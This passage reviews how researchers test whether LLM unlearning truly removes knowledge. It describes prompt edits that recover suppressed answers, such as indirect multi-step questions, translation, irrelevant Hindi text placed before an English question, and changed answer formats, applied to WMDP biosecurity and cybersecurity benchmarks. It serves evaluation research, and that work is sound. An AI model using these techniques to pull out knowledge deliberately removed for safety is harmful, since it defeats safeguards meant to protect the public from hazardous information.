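| Llama-3.1-8B, RWKU | 20.1% (98.6%) | 27.0% (97.2%) | 33.9% (84.1%) |
| Phi-4-mini, RWKU | 23.1% (94.1%) | 30.3% (92.6%) | 37.3% (78.4%) |
| Granite-3.2-8B, RWKU | 19.8% (98.2%) | 27.2% (96.9%) | 32.7% (80.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU | 20.6% (92.8%) | 26.8% (86.3%) | 33.7% (78.6%) |

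The base models did worse as the questions got longer, while the unlearned models did better. With Llama on RWKU, this held for all twelve variants. ULD, which forgot the most, rose from 11.2% to 18.7% to 28.1%, and task vectors rose from 28.3% to 44.5% to 54.1%. The ranking of the methods stayed close to the ranking on RWKU's own forget questions (rank correlation 0.87). So the indirect questions affect how much the models appear to have forgotten more than they affect which method looks best.

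Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each length separately, so the questions aren't matched pairs. The three-step example, for instance, asks about King's wife, while the shorter ones ask about authorship. Each run also unlearned only 1% of the benchmark's targets (two people), and the results are averages of three runs. The overall rise is hard to dismiss because it is consistent across models and methods, but the exact size of each gap is less certain.

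Aliases had a much smaller effect. Replacing the intermediate entity in a two-step question with another of its names raised the average from 27.0% to 29.4%, with gains of 1.2 to 5.2 points in all twelve variants. The base model's score barely changed (97.2% to 97.4%). The swap didn't change the unlearning target's name, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the models depend on that name. Prompting the models to solve the two-step questions one step at a time left the average almost unchanged, at 26.9%.

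### Does the indirect question take a different route through the network?

Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the path a model normally uses for direct questions and leaves another path open. They examined this with PatchScopes, which inserts the internal representation of a question at some layer into a prompt of the form "cat is cat, table is table, X is". The model's continuation indicates what the representation stood for.

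With the direct question about *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. With the two-step version, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost completely failed to resolve the direct question but still resolved both steps of the two-step version.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Shah and colleagues describe their analysis as qualitative, and it follows a single example, chosen because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the indirect one. The model has 32 layers, so "layers 12 to 32" includes much of the middle. The explanation also fits badly with a result from Wang and colleagues. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the correct answer to a target question rose sharply in the ranking of possible next words in the middle layers, where Shah and colleagues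 think the disruption happens. The two groups used different models and ways of reading the layers, so both observations could be right, but neither establishes why the longer questions still elicit the fact.

### When the edited question is harder for any model

Longer questions are harder even for a model that has forgotten nothing, which can hide recovery. On TOFU, after unlearning with plain DPO, Llama answered 33.3% of the two-step questions correctly and 32.1% of the three-step ones. The base model's accuracy fell more, from 86.3% to 78.6%, so the unlearned model kept 39% of the base model's accuracy on two steps and 41% on three. Without the base model's scores, it would look as if the third step made no difference or slightly increased forgetting.

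For Llama on RWKU, the same adjustment makes the trend steeper. The average unlearned model kept 20% of the base model's accuracy on one-step questions, 28% on two-step questions and 40% on three-step questions.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, build this adjustment into their score:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy of the base model}}$$

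The study tested six unlearning methods on three models, using six kinds of indirect question alongside the direct ones. A language model wrote the questions under instructions not to name the connecting fact. For instance, "In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" depends on his French citizenship but doesn't mention France. Other models then checked that each question broke down into the intended steps and had only one answer.

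When difficulty is taken into account, the results are less uniform than Shah and colleagues'. Forget quality was lower on two-step chains than on direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and lower on questions using an alias in 11, both close to an even split. On Llama-3.1-8B, task vectors removed 59.0% of the base accuracy on direct questions and 39.8% on aliases, whereas RMU removed 22.0% on direct questions and 81.6% on aliases. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a two-step chain or an alias will make recovery easier for a given method.

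Some questions have fewer possible answers than others, which may add to the irregularity. There are only a few continents, so a model that has lost the information about Louis Joseph's citizenship can still guess "Europe" and be right. Dividing by the base model's accuracy doesn't remove these lucky guesses.

Running the base model also doesn't account for the damage unlearning does to the connecting facts. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the unlearned Llama models answered on average 61.7% of questions about facts one step away from the target, compared with 98.9% for the base model. Their example of such a fact is that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*, which the two-step question relies on. A model that has lost this fact may fail to name the author even though it retains the fact of who wrote the book. Testers can address this by asking for the connecting fact separately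 and reporting results both for all chains and for those in which the connecting fact survived.

### Did the model keep the fact or work it out?

A model that answers an indirect question correctly may have retained the target fact, or it may have inferred it from other facts that unlearning did not target. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer outputs the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer from them that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

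To measure how often this is possible, Wei and colleagues chose 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, from YAGO3-10, a database of facts about people, places and organisations. After unlearning, they searched for chains of up to three facts linking the target fact's subject to its object. The model answered "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" for each candidate fact. A fact counted as known if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, was at most 1 bit, the value when "Yes" and one other answer each have a probability of one half.

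A stronger language model then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts retained by the unlearned model, on their own, implied the target. The effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in this rating compared with the model before unlearning, so a score of 1 means that the retained facts no longer imply the target at all.

One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy for this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, past the threshold, so a direct test would count it as forgotten. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from them. This inference is a reasonable guess rather than a proof, which is why the ratings are on a scale.

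In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up, the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower when the judge's assessment included the supporting facts than when it covered only the target. Some of the larger percentage drops are between very low scores, such as 0.027 to 0.007. Others are also substantial in absolute terms, such as the fall from 0.715 to 0.516 for Qwen unlearned with SCRUB, a method that trains the new model to diverge from the old one only on the forget set.

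Because the judge does the reasoning, these results show that a capable reader could infer the target from the supporting facts, not that the unlearned model combines those facts itself when asked an indirect question. On a sample of 50 targets, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, although the judge sometimes missed longer chains and the students sometimes missed paths in large graphs.

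A reference model is the cleanest way to separate knowledge that unlearning left behind from inference and guessing, because it can draw the same inferences from the retained facts and make the same lucky guesses. If it answers 15% of the indirect questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 40%, inference and guessing can account for about 15 points, and the remaining 25 are evidence of leftover knowledge.

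UGBench has such a model. On the ZsRE questions that need an extra step, the reference version of Phi-1.3B had an overlap of 49.1, compared with 98.8 for the version unlearned with gradient ascent. Most of that difference must come from what the model learned from the forget set, since both versions had access to the retained facts. Shah and colleagues could have made the same comparison for the invented authors in TOFU, but they report only the base model.

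Without a reference model, the evaluator has to check whether the supporting facts imply the target fact. The name of a novel's protagonist, Jack Torrance, doesn't imply who wrote it, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model kept the link to King. The crater on Mount Fuji does imply the target fact, so a model that answers correctly could have either remembered that fact or inferred it from the crater.

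If the clues might imply the answer, the evaluator can ask the unlearned model for each supporting fact, then give another model the same facts with invented names to see whether it can infer the answer. For example, a model told that the fictional Mount Orrin has a crater formed by volcanic activity should be able to infer that it is a volcano. If the unlearned model answers correctly even though it lacks the supporting facts or they are not enough to infer the answer, it has probably kept the target fact. These checks cover only the supporting facts that someone thought to look for.

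A more direct test is to unlearn the supporting facts as well and see whether the indirect answer disappears. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) searches backwards from the target to find which premises must also be unlearned. If the answer disappears, that would suggest the model had inferred it from the supporting facts. But the extra training could also have damaged the model's knowledge of the target fact, so the evaluator needs to compare the result with a model that unlearns an equal number of unrelated facts instead.

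Whether inference counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the forget set, inference is not a failure, because the retrained model would also infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter goal: the target must not be deducible from any set of retained facts. It calls unlearning that removes the fact but leaves it deducible "superficial", and prefers solutions that remove as few other facts as possible. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark built on a graph of facts, likewise tests for leakage within three steps of the target and requires unrelated facts in the same neighbourhood to survive.

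Pursuing the stricter goal can also change the model's answers about neighbouring facts. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the highest effectiveness score for Llama was 0.904, but only 17.5% of those answers stayed the same. NPO offered the best compromise in one set-up, with a score of 0.585 and 93.6% of the answers unchanged.

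## Changing the language and the surrounding text

Replacing a name or a technical term leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including its language. Most unlearning methods train on text in one language, usually English, and benchmarks tend to ask each question by itself in a fixed layout. A model could learn to withhold an answer only under those conditions. Evaluators can check for this by translating the question or changing the text around it.

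The examples below assume that a developer has tried to remove the knowledge that the pancreas makes insulin.

| Edit | Example | Intended change | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | ¿Qué órgano produce la insulina? | Language | Vocabulary, and how well the model understands the question |
| Irrelevant text in English | A paragraph about a cat in a meadow, then the question | Surrounding text | Length of the prompt |
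| Irrelevant text in another language | A Hindi paragraph, then the question in English | Language of the surrounding text | Length, script and the language of the reply |
| Solved examples on another subject | Five law questions with answers, then the question | Surrounding text | The model sees what form an answer should take |
| Neutral opening sentence | "This is a piece of news", then the question | First words of the prompt | Some openings also contain an instruction |
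| Several turns | One message mentions insulin, and the next asks which organ makes it | Position of the question's parts | Earlier messages may give extra clues |

Translation replaces nearly every word, so if the answer comes back, the model may have depended on English in general or on one English term. To separate these explanations, a tester can compare a Hindi question that keeps the English word "insulin" with an English question that puts that word in Hindi script ("Which organ makes इंसुलिन?"). If only the second restores the answer, the English term is the likelier cue. The choice of language also matters for names, because "Mark Twain" is spelled the same way in Spanish but not in Russian or Hindi.

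The base model must also answer the translated questions. Suppose it gets 70% of four-option questions right in English and 40% in Hindi, and the unlearned model gets 28% and 35%. Chance is 25%, so the unlearned model keeps 10 of the base model's 15 points above chance in Hindi, but only 3 of 45 in English. The rise from 28% to 35% on its own makes this difference look minor.

### A rise of 1,750% that stays below chance

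Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 40 prompt edits. They translated questions into eleven languages, put English, Latin or Hindi text before them, or added five solved examples from one of 17 other subjects. They also turned questions into poems and conversations, replaced jargon with plain words or placeholders, and combined some of these edits.

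They unlearned each model with RMU and with LLMU, which applies gradient ascent to the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on retain text close to the base model's. One forget set was Wikipedia articles on biology, and they tested those models on ten MMLU subjects related to biology. The other was WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity text, and they tested those models on WMDP's own questions.

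Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi produced the largest increase in accuracy, 1,750%, for Llama unlearned with LLMU. Accuracy rose from 1.0% (about 20 of 1,987 questions) to 17.8% (about 350), which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would score about 25%. This model scored 1% because it mostly failed to give a valid answer, and a reply that names none of the options counts as wrong. Doshi and Stickland's selection procedure favoured models that fail this way. They looked for versions that scored below 20% on the forget questions while keeping reasonable general abilities, and a model that always picks an option at random is unlikely to score that low. They selected every model this way except Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, for which they used the model that Li and colleagues had published.

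Some of the missing answers probably come from general damage to the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to about two billion after it unlearned biology with LLMU.

### Separating more answers from better answers

Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Write $s$ for the share of questions answered and $a$ for the accuracy on those questions. Then

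$$\text{reported accuracy} = s \times a$$

so dividing the reported accuracy by $a$ gives $s$. An edit can raise the reported accuracy by increasing either factor, but an increase in $s$ alone may just mean that the model guesses more often. To compare the scores fairly with chance, one can credit each unanswered question with the 25% that a guess would earn on average:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = s \times a + 0.25\,(1-s)$$

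Zephyr with RMU had a reported accuracy of 14.6% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and an accuracy of 39.1% on those it answered, so it answered about 37% of them, and its adjusted accuracy was 30.3%. In Hindi the two figures were 29.3% and 32.1%, so it answered 91%, and its adjusted accuracy was 31.5%. The reported accuracy doubled, but the adjusted accuracy rose by only about one point. This rise could easily be chance, because the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points with 1,273 questions, and Hindi was the best of about 40 edits.

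The table shows the same calculation for all twelve of Doshi and Stickland's comparisons, using the edit with the highest reported accuracy for each. All figures are percentages, and the arrows run from the unedited to the edited questions. The base model's score is for the unedited questions.

| Test | Model and method | Best edit | Reported accuracy | Share answered | Adjusted accuracy | Base model |
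|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | Zephyr, LLMU | Physics examples | 7.4 → 25.9 | 16 → 48 | 28.5 → 38.8 | 64.6 |
| MMLU biology | Zephyr, RMU | Telugu | 9.7 → 29.8 | 25 → 96 | 28.4 → 30.9 | 64.6 |
| MMLU biology | Llama, LLMU | Chemistry examples | 11.7 → 39.6 | 20 → 62 | 31.6 → 49.2 | 69.6 |
| MMLU biology | Llama, RMU | Jurisprudence examples | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 28.7 → 40.4 | 69.6 |
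| WMDP biosecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | Bengali | 18.5 → 25.4 | 27 → 76 | 36.8 → 31.3 | 66.3 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Zephyr, RMU | Hindi | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 30.3 → 31.5 | 66.3 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Llama, LLMU | Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 26.7 → 43.2 | 71.0 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Llama, RMU | Mathematics examples | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 26.7 → 28.8 | 71.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | None helped | 14.3 | 22 | 33.7 | 42.0 |
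| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, RMU | Law examples | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 28.9 → 32.9 | 42.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Llama, LLMU | Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 25.5 → 33.3 | 46.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Llama, RMU | Plain words | 6.0 → 16.4 | 18 → 60 | 26.5 → 26.4 | 46.6 |

For RMU on WMDP, the adjustment removes nearly all of the apparent recovery. The largest remaining rise is about four points, and one score doesn't rise at all. In the Farsi case, a rise of about eight points remains, which is a little over a third of the gap between the adjusted starting score and the base model's 46.6%. This is still evidence of recovery, but much weaker than a 1,750% increase suggests.

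Four other adjusted scores rose by 10 to 18 points, and guessing can't explain increases that large. The clearest case is Llama with LLMU on MMLU biology. With five chemistry examples in the prompt, the share of questions answered tripled, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 57.2% to 64.3%. If the examples had only taught the model to reply with a letter, the additional answers would have been guesses, and that accuracy should have fallen.

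### The answered questions may be the easier ones

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers is a poor guide to how it would have scored on the rest. Zephyr with LLMU answered only 27% of the biosecurity questions but got 68.9% of those right, slightly more than the base model's 66.5% on the questions it answered. LLMU may have left the knowledge intact and only stopped the model from answering most questions. Or the model may have answered only the easiest questions, or those that looked least like the forget set, and lost the knowledge needed for the others.

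The Bengali result fits the second explanation better, since the model answered 76% of the questions and its accuracy on those fell to 33.3%. But Zephyr may simply be weak in Bengali. Scoring the base model on the questions the unlearned model answered would show whether those questions were easier. Another option is to check which of the four letters the unlearned model assigns the highest probability, even when it outputs something else.

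Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, did the latter. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families, using WMDP's biosecurity questions and edits modelled on Doshi and Stickland's. A reply counted as an answer only if its next token was A, B, C or D. In their main comparison, they scored any other reply as 25%, the same chance credit as in the table. They also scored the most probable of the four letters, whatever the model output.

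For Zephyr with RMU, they found that the model answered 36.9% of the unedited questions and that its most probable letter was right for 30.2% of all questions, close to the calculated 30.3%. On the unanswered questions, that letter was right 25.2% of the time, so the chance credit is accurate for this model. They did not test LLMU, so the chance credit remains an assumption for that method. If an LLMU model's most probable letter was right more often than chance on the questions it didn't answer, its adjusted accuracy before the edit is too low, and the rise is too large.

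Across all of Jang and colleagues' edits, Zephyr with RMU scored between 27.4% and 33.4% when its most probable letter was taken as its answer. The share of questions it answered varied much more. With Hindi translations it answered about 51%, whereas Doshi and Stickland's figures imply 91% for the same published model. Differences in translation or scoring could explain the gap, but there was little or no recovery in either case.

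The two studies therefore agree on RMU for WMDP, despite their different conclusions. Doshi and Stickland infer that unlearning teaches the model a filter that makes it refuse, citing a separate experiment in which fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy. Jang and colleagues argue that formatting explains many of the reported recoveries. Their explanation holds for RMU on WMDP, but not for the larger adjusted rises after LLMU or after RMU on the Wikipedia articles.

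Some of the edits are also weaker tests than they appear. In Jang and colleagues' placeholder version, the prompt stated what each placeholder stood for before the question, so it still contained the technical term. Their plain-word version rewrote the question but apparently not the answer options. Thaker and colleagues had found that a single term in a wrong option can disrupt a model unlearned with RMU, so a score that stays low after either edit doesn't rule out a reaction to vocabulary.

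### Hindi text before an English question

One edit did produce a large recovery in Jang and colleagues' tests. Zephyr unlearned with ELM got about 30% of the unedited biosecurity questions right, but 57.3% when a passage of irrelevant Hindi came before the English question. The base model scored 66.5% on the unedited questions, so the passage restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy. With the Hindi text, the unlearned model answered 98.7% of the questions, so the chance credit makes almost no difference to this score.

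The effect also appeared with two other base models. Standard evaluation software, which gave slightly lower scores for the Hindi passage on Zephyr, produced these accuracies after unlearning with ELM:

| Base model | Unedited | English text first | Latin text first | Hindi text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
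| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |

Translating the whole question into Hindi did not have this effect, and Zephyr with ELM scored 28.3%, close to chance. That score could reflect the model's poor Hindi as well as successful unlearning, whereas the test with the Hindi passage kept the question itself in English.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression trained with ELM. They didn't test this, and the three passages differ in more than language. The English one is a series of short scenes about cats, magicians and campfires, while the Hindi one is about its own use as placeholder text for page layouts. The Hindi passage also appears to be the longest, and Hindi usually takes more tokens than English for the same number of characters.

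The English passage raised Mistral's score by less than two points, even though it has about 1,000 characters and ELM trains on passages of at most 700. This weakens the explanation that a long opening text matters because it pushes the question further from the start than anything in that training. An evaluator could test the remaining explanations by matching the passages for number of tokens, translating one passage into several languages, and shortening the Hindi text in steps. The evaluator should also test the same passages on the base model and with a set of benign questions, to show how much the extra text affects a model in general.

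Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the models' internal representations. With ELM, the probes were much more accurate when the Hindi passage was present. The passage therefore changed how the model processed the question as well as which letter it produced. A probe used only on the usual prompt would have missed much of this knowledge.

None of the other methods showed a comparable rise. For Zephyr with RMU, the accuracy of the most probable letter was 30.2% without the passage and 30.7% with it. Two other methods, PB&J and RR, were also stable and kept the models' general abilities close to those of the base models. The remaining four were stable, but their models did worse on tinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of MMLU. Llama-3 scored 47.4% after unlearning with Tamper Attack Resistance, one of the four, compared with 56.0% after RMU. A damaged model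 may retain the target knowledge but fail to answer questions about it, so stable low scores are weaker evidence of removal for those four methods.

### Does unlearning carry over to other languages?

The evidence varies by method. Tests of the Harry Potter model in Russian and Spanish were inconclusive, but later studies cover more methods and languages.

Jang and colleagues translated the biosecurity questions into ten languages and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Zephyr with ELM scored between 28.8% and 32.8%, and Zephyr with RMU between 27.4% and 30.6%. The French and German results are probably the most informative, since the base model is likely to know those languages better than Bengali or Farsi. ELM scored 29.6% in French and 29.0% in German, and RMU scored 29.7% and 28.4%. With both methods, unlearning with English text seems to have affected at least some other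 languages too.

In Doshi and Stickland's tests of LLMU, by contrast, Llama's adjusted accuracy on biosecurity rose from 26.7% in English to 43.2% in Hindi. Either the unlearning was weaker in Hindi or the translated questions no longer set off the behaviour that stopped the model from answering.

Neither study reports how the base models did on the translated questions, which makes the low scores harder to interpret than the high one. A model can't get 43% of four-option questions right by guessing, so the Hindi result is evidence of remaining knowledge whatever the base model's score. A score of 28% in Bengali could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model never understood the questions. Benign questions in the same language would help to distinguish these explanations, since a model that also fails those has a language problem or general damage.

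A useful test set would include at least one language that the base model handles well and one with a different script. Averages over many languages can hide recovery in one of them, especially if the base model is at chance in several others.

### The opening line

ECO's reliance on the word "college" shows that the line naming a WMDP question's subject can be a strong cue. Thaker and colleagues reported this result for the first version of the ECO preprint, in which the classifier was trained on the benchmark's questions rather than on the forget text supplied for unlearning.

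When the classifier labels a prompt as a forget question, ECO alters the prompt's internal representation so that the model answers badly. If the classifier recognises benign questions only by the word "college", it could therefore make the model answer badly whenever a user asks a college biology question without using that word.

Models whose weights have changed can also react to this line. Doshi and Stickland removed the subject's name from their prompts because including it made the models more likely to refuse. Evaluators should therefore report the opening line they use and vary it by deleting it, keeping it without a subject, or naming an unrelated subject such as astronomy. Naming an unrelated subject is especially useful with target questions, because it keeps the format intact and removes only the advance notice of the topic.

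### Neutral openings and pictures

Two studies from 2026 put a short sentence before the question. Both tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, tested six unlearning methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B with questions about 500 public figures. They chose at random among five openings, including "This is a piece of news" (with a typing error in the original). Two of the others instruct the model, one to give its best guess if it is unsure and the other to answer directly and briefly. Either instruction could change how often the model refuses or how long its reply is, so a higher score wouldn't show that the model had depended on the opening words.

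Recovery here means the relative increase in word overlap with the correct answer. When the task was to remove only sensitive facts about each person, text edits had the most effect on Qwen after gradient ascent and after gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on a retain set. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model badly. Its word overlap on retained questions had fallen from 0.750 to 0.312, and its output in a published example was mostly blank lines. An opening sentence that only helped the model write coherent text again would count as recovery by this measure.

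For Gemma with NPO on the same task, the reported increase was about 2.0, meaning that the overlap tripled. This doesn't fit the main results for open-ended questions, where the overlap after unlearning was 0.575. Tripling that would exceed the measure's maximum of 1. NPO had also removed very little, since the overlap before unlearning was 0.584. The reported increase shouldn't count as evidence of recovery until someone resolves the discrepancy.

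Another comparison from PPU-Bench is more convincing. Each question comes in two versions, one with the person's name and one with a photograph and a phrase such as "the person in the image". The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on target questions before and after unlearning with gradient difference, aimed at forgetting 30% of the people.

| Model | With a photograph | With the name |
|---|---|---|
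| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.7% → 10.7% | 62.5% → 62.9% |

The base models did about equally well on both versions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The unlearned models retained the facts but no longer gave them in response to a picture. Guang and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly suppress recognition of a person's face. Testing only with photographs, as in the multimodal part of the benchmark, would have made the unlearning look very effective.

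*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of openings to test its own method on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In this method, a copy of the original model receives instructions about what to withhold and guides the unlearned model's replies token by token. The method lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forget set from 59.2% to 11.2%. Adding a neutral opening changed forget-set accuracy from 11.2% to 10.4% and accuracy on retained questions from 60.5% to 60.1%.

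The forget-set scores in this test are all multiples of 0.8%, which suggests a set of about 125 questions. The difference between 11.2% and 10.4% would then be one answer. Such a small difference is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the first few words of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the facts were removed, because a model trained to withhold facts can do so just as consistently. Ding and colleagues didn't test the other unlearning methods this way, so the results don't show whether CUSE is unusually stable.

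### Spreading the question over several turns

A tester can also spread a question over several messages, first saying that a question about a hormone is coming, then naming insulin, and finally asking which organ makes it. The last message doesn't contain the trigger term, so a model or filter that looks only at that message would miss it.

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case with 80 conversations based on TOFU. The conversations used examples with at least two sensitive facts and supplied clues to those facts one turn at a time. The paper's method, D2F, teaches a model to leave the sensitive facts out of an answer but keep the rest. When asked about an author, the model might omit the parents' occupations and still describe the books.

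The model withheld 96% of target facts when asked a single question and 95% over several turns, a difference of about one conversation. Word overlap with the original answers rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.47. On retained questions, the overlap fell from 0.92 to 0.82, but a separate measure of retained knowledge stayed at 0.92. The conversation format seems to have affected the wording of the model's benign answers more than what the model disclosed.

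This result is encouraging for D2F, but Cong and colleagues ran the test only on their own method. The test also changes more than the surface cue, because the added clues give the model information that the original question didn't contain. If the model had given more correct answers, they could have come from remaining knowledge, inference or repeating the clues.

A cleaner test would use three versions with the same content: the original question, the same words divided among several messages, and the original question after a few exchanges about something unrelated. The second version tests whether the model depends on seeing the whole question at once, and the third tests whether it depends on the question coming first. A version that adds clues should be compared with a single message containing all of them. If the model answers correctly only when the clues arrive in separate messages,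 the extra information can't be the reason.

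## Changing the task and the answer format

Translating a multiple-choice question or putting extra text in front of it doesn't change the task, because the model still has to choose one of four letters. Evaluators can also test the same fact with a different task.

| Format | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | In which US state was Mark Twain born? | Missouri |
| Fill in the blank | Mark Twain was born in the state of ___. | Missouri |
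| Multiple choice | In which US state was Mark Twain born? A. Ohio B. Missouri C. Texas D. Maine | B |
| Letter by letter | Spell out the US state in which Mark Twain was born, one letter at a time. | M-i-s-s-o-u-r-i |

Most unlearning losses act on particular strings of tokens, so results will probably differ across the four rows. With refusal tuning, a model can learn to reply "I do not know" to questions about Twain without changing how it completes a sentence or chooses a letter. Gradient ascent makes "Missouri" less probable after the words that preceded it in the forget text, and this effect should carry over best to the fill-in-the-blank version. In the multiple-choice version, "Missouri" is already in the prompt and the correct token is "B", which the training never made less probable. The spelled-out answer consists of tokens such as "M" and "i", whose probabilities the training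 also left mostly unchanged.

Standard benchmarks would often miss dependence on the answer format. At least eight of the benchmarks listed by Qiu and colleagues use a single format. Four, including TOFU, use only short answers, and four, including WMDP, use only multiple choice.

### The same facts in four formats

Ye and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called ORT to measure the effect of format. It covers 200 public figures and tests the same facts in all four formats above, so the facts are not harder in one format than in another. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in each format. They call the pattern they found form-dependent bias.

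Refusal tuning cut the answer's probability by 58% on open questions but by less than 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent cut it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 20% on multiple choice and 15% on letter-by-letter answers. Both methods worked best in the format closest to the one they train on.

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so a model that starts more of its replies with "I do not know" has to give less probability to other replies, including the correct one. The 58% therefore doesn't mean that the model lost more than half of what it knew. The small fall on multiple choice is more informative, since it suggests that the fact was still available whenever the prompt didn't set off the refusal.

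### Correcting for chance

Percentage drops are not directly comparable across these formats. A model that has completely forgotten Twain's birthplace may give "Missouri" a probability close to zero in an open question. In multiple choice, a model that has forgotten it but still picks a letter gives the correct one a probability of about 25% on average. The largest drop that forgetting alone can produce is therefore much smaller. A fairer measure divides the drop by the distance to that floor. If $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning and $p_1$ the probability afterwards,

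$$\text{corrected drop} = \frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0-0.25}$$

With a starting probability of about 0.7, gradient ascent's 20% drop takes the model to 0.56, a loss of 0.14 out of a possible 0.45, or about 31%. Refusal tuning's 5.7% drop becomes about 9%. The correction narrows the gaps, but 9% is still far below 58%, and 31% is clearly below 49%.

Even the corrected figure makes refusal tuning look more effective than it was, because the 25% floor applies only to a model that keeps answering with letters. A model that refused would put most of its probability on the refusal, and the probability of the correct letter could fall well below 25%, so a large drop on multiple choice was possible.

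Letter-by-letter answers may also have a floor. Once a model has produced "M-i-s-s-o-u", it can easily predict the last two letters if it can spell. If the score averages over letters, it will stay fairly high for long words even when the fact is gone, and gradient ascent's 15% would understate the forgetting. The floor depends on the word, so subtracting a single constant would not correct for it. Scoring a reference model that never learned the facts would give the floor for each word.

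General damage can distort the comparison in the other direction, by making unlearning appear to carry over to a distant format. On Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of letter-by-letter answers for the target facts by 80%, but it also cut the probability of retained facts by 72%, so most of the effect was not specific to the target.

### Five more formats for TOFU

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the same question earlier, using TOFU's invented authors, in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*. They rewrote the benchmark's questions in five additional formats, a suite now known as ReLU. GPT-3.5 wrote the shortened answers and the wrong options, and the researchers checked them by hand.

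| Format | What the model does | Expected after real removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picks one of two, three or four options | Chance level |
| Cloze | Completes a passage whose final words are missing | Low probability for the missing words |
| Analogy | Sees a fact about a retained author and gives the matching fact about another author | Failure on forgotten authors |
| Odd one out | Finds the one fact that comes from the forget set among retained facts, or the reverse | A higher score than before |
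| Comprehension | Reads a paragraph about the author, then answers questions on it | No change |

In the last two formats, a falling score indicates a problem with the unlearning. A model trained on all the authors cannot distinguish facts in the forget set from the others. After real removal, the forgotten fact should look unfamiliar, so the model should identify it as the odd one out more often. The comprehension test puts the answer in the prompt, so a model can pass without the target knowledge. If it fails, the unlearning has either damaged its reading comprehension or trained it to withhold the answer even when the prompt supplies it.

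Joshi and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference and a variant of gradient ascent that penalises changes on the retain set, using Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. On open questions about the forget set, Llama scored far lower after unlearning than before, which suggested that unlearning had worked. On the cloze version, it stayed closer to its original score. They conclude that testing with a single format makes unlearning look better than it is.

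That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison behind it is rough. Open questions are scored by word overlap, multiple choice by accuracy, and the cloze test by probability per token, which was so low that the chart shows it multiplied by ten to make it visible. A smaller gap on one scale doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting than a larger gap on another.

The baseline is also a problem, because Joshi and colleagues expect an unlearned model to match the pretrained one, which was not trained on any TOFU author. TOFU's reference model would be a better baseline. It has learned the usual style of TOFU answers, so its answers share some words with the correct ones even for authors it wasn't trained on. An unlearned model can score higher than the pretrained one for the same reason, without retaining any information about the target.

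For some facts, the unlearned model chose the right multiple-choice option but failed to produce the answer in another format, while for others it did well on the open question but failed in another format. Ordinary models are also inconsistent across formats, so interpreting these examples requires testing the model on the same facts before unlearning.

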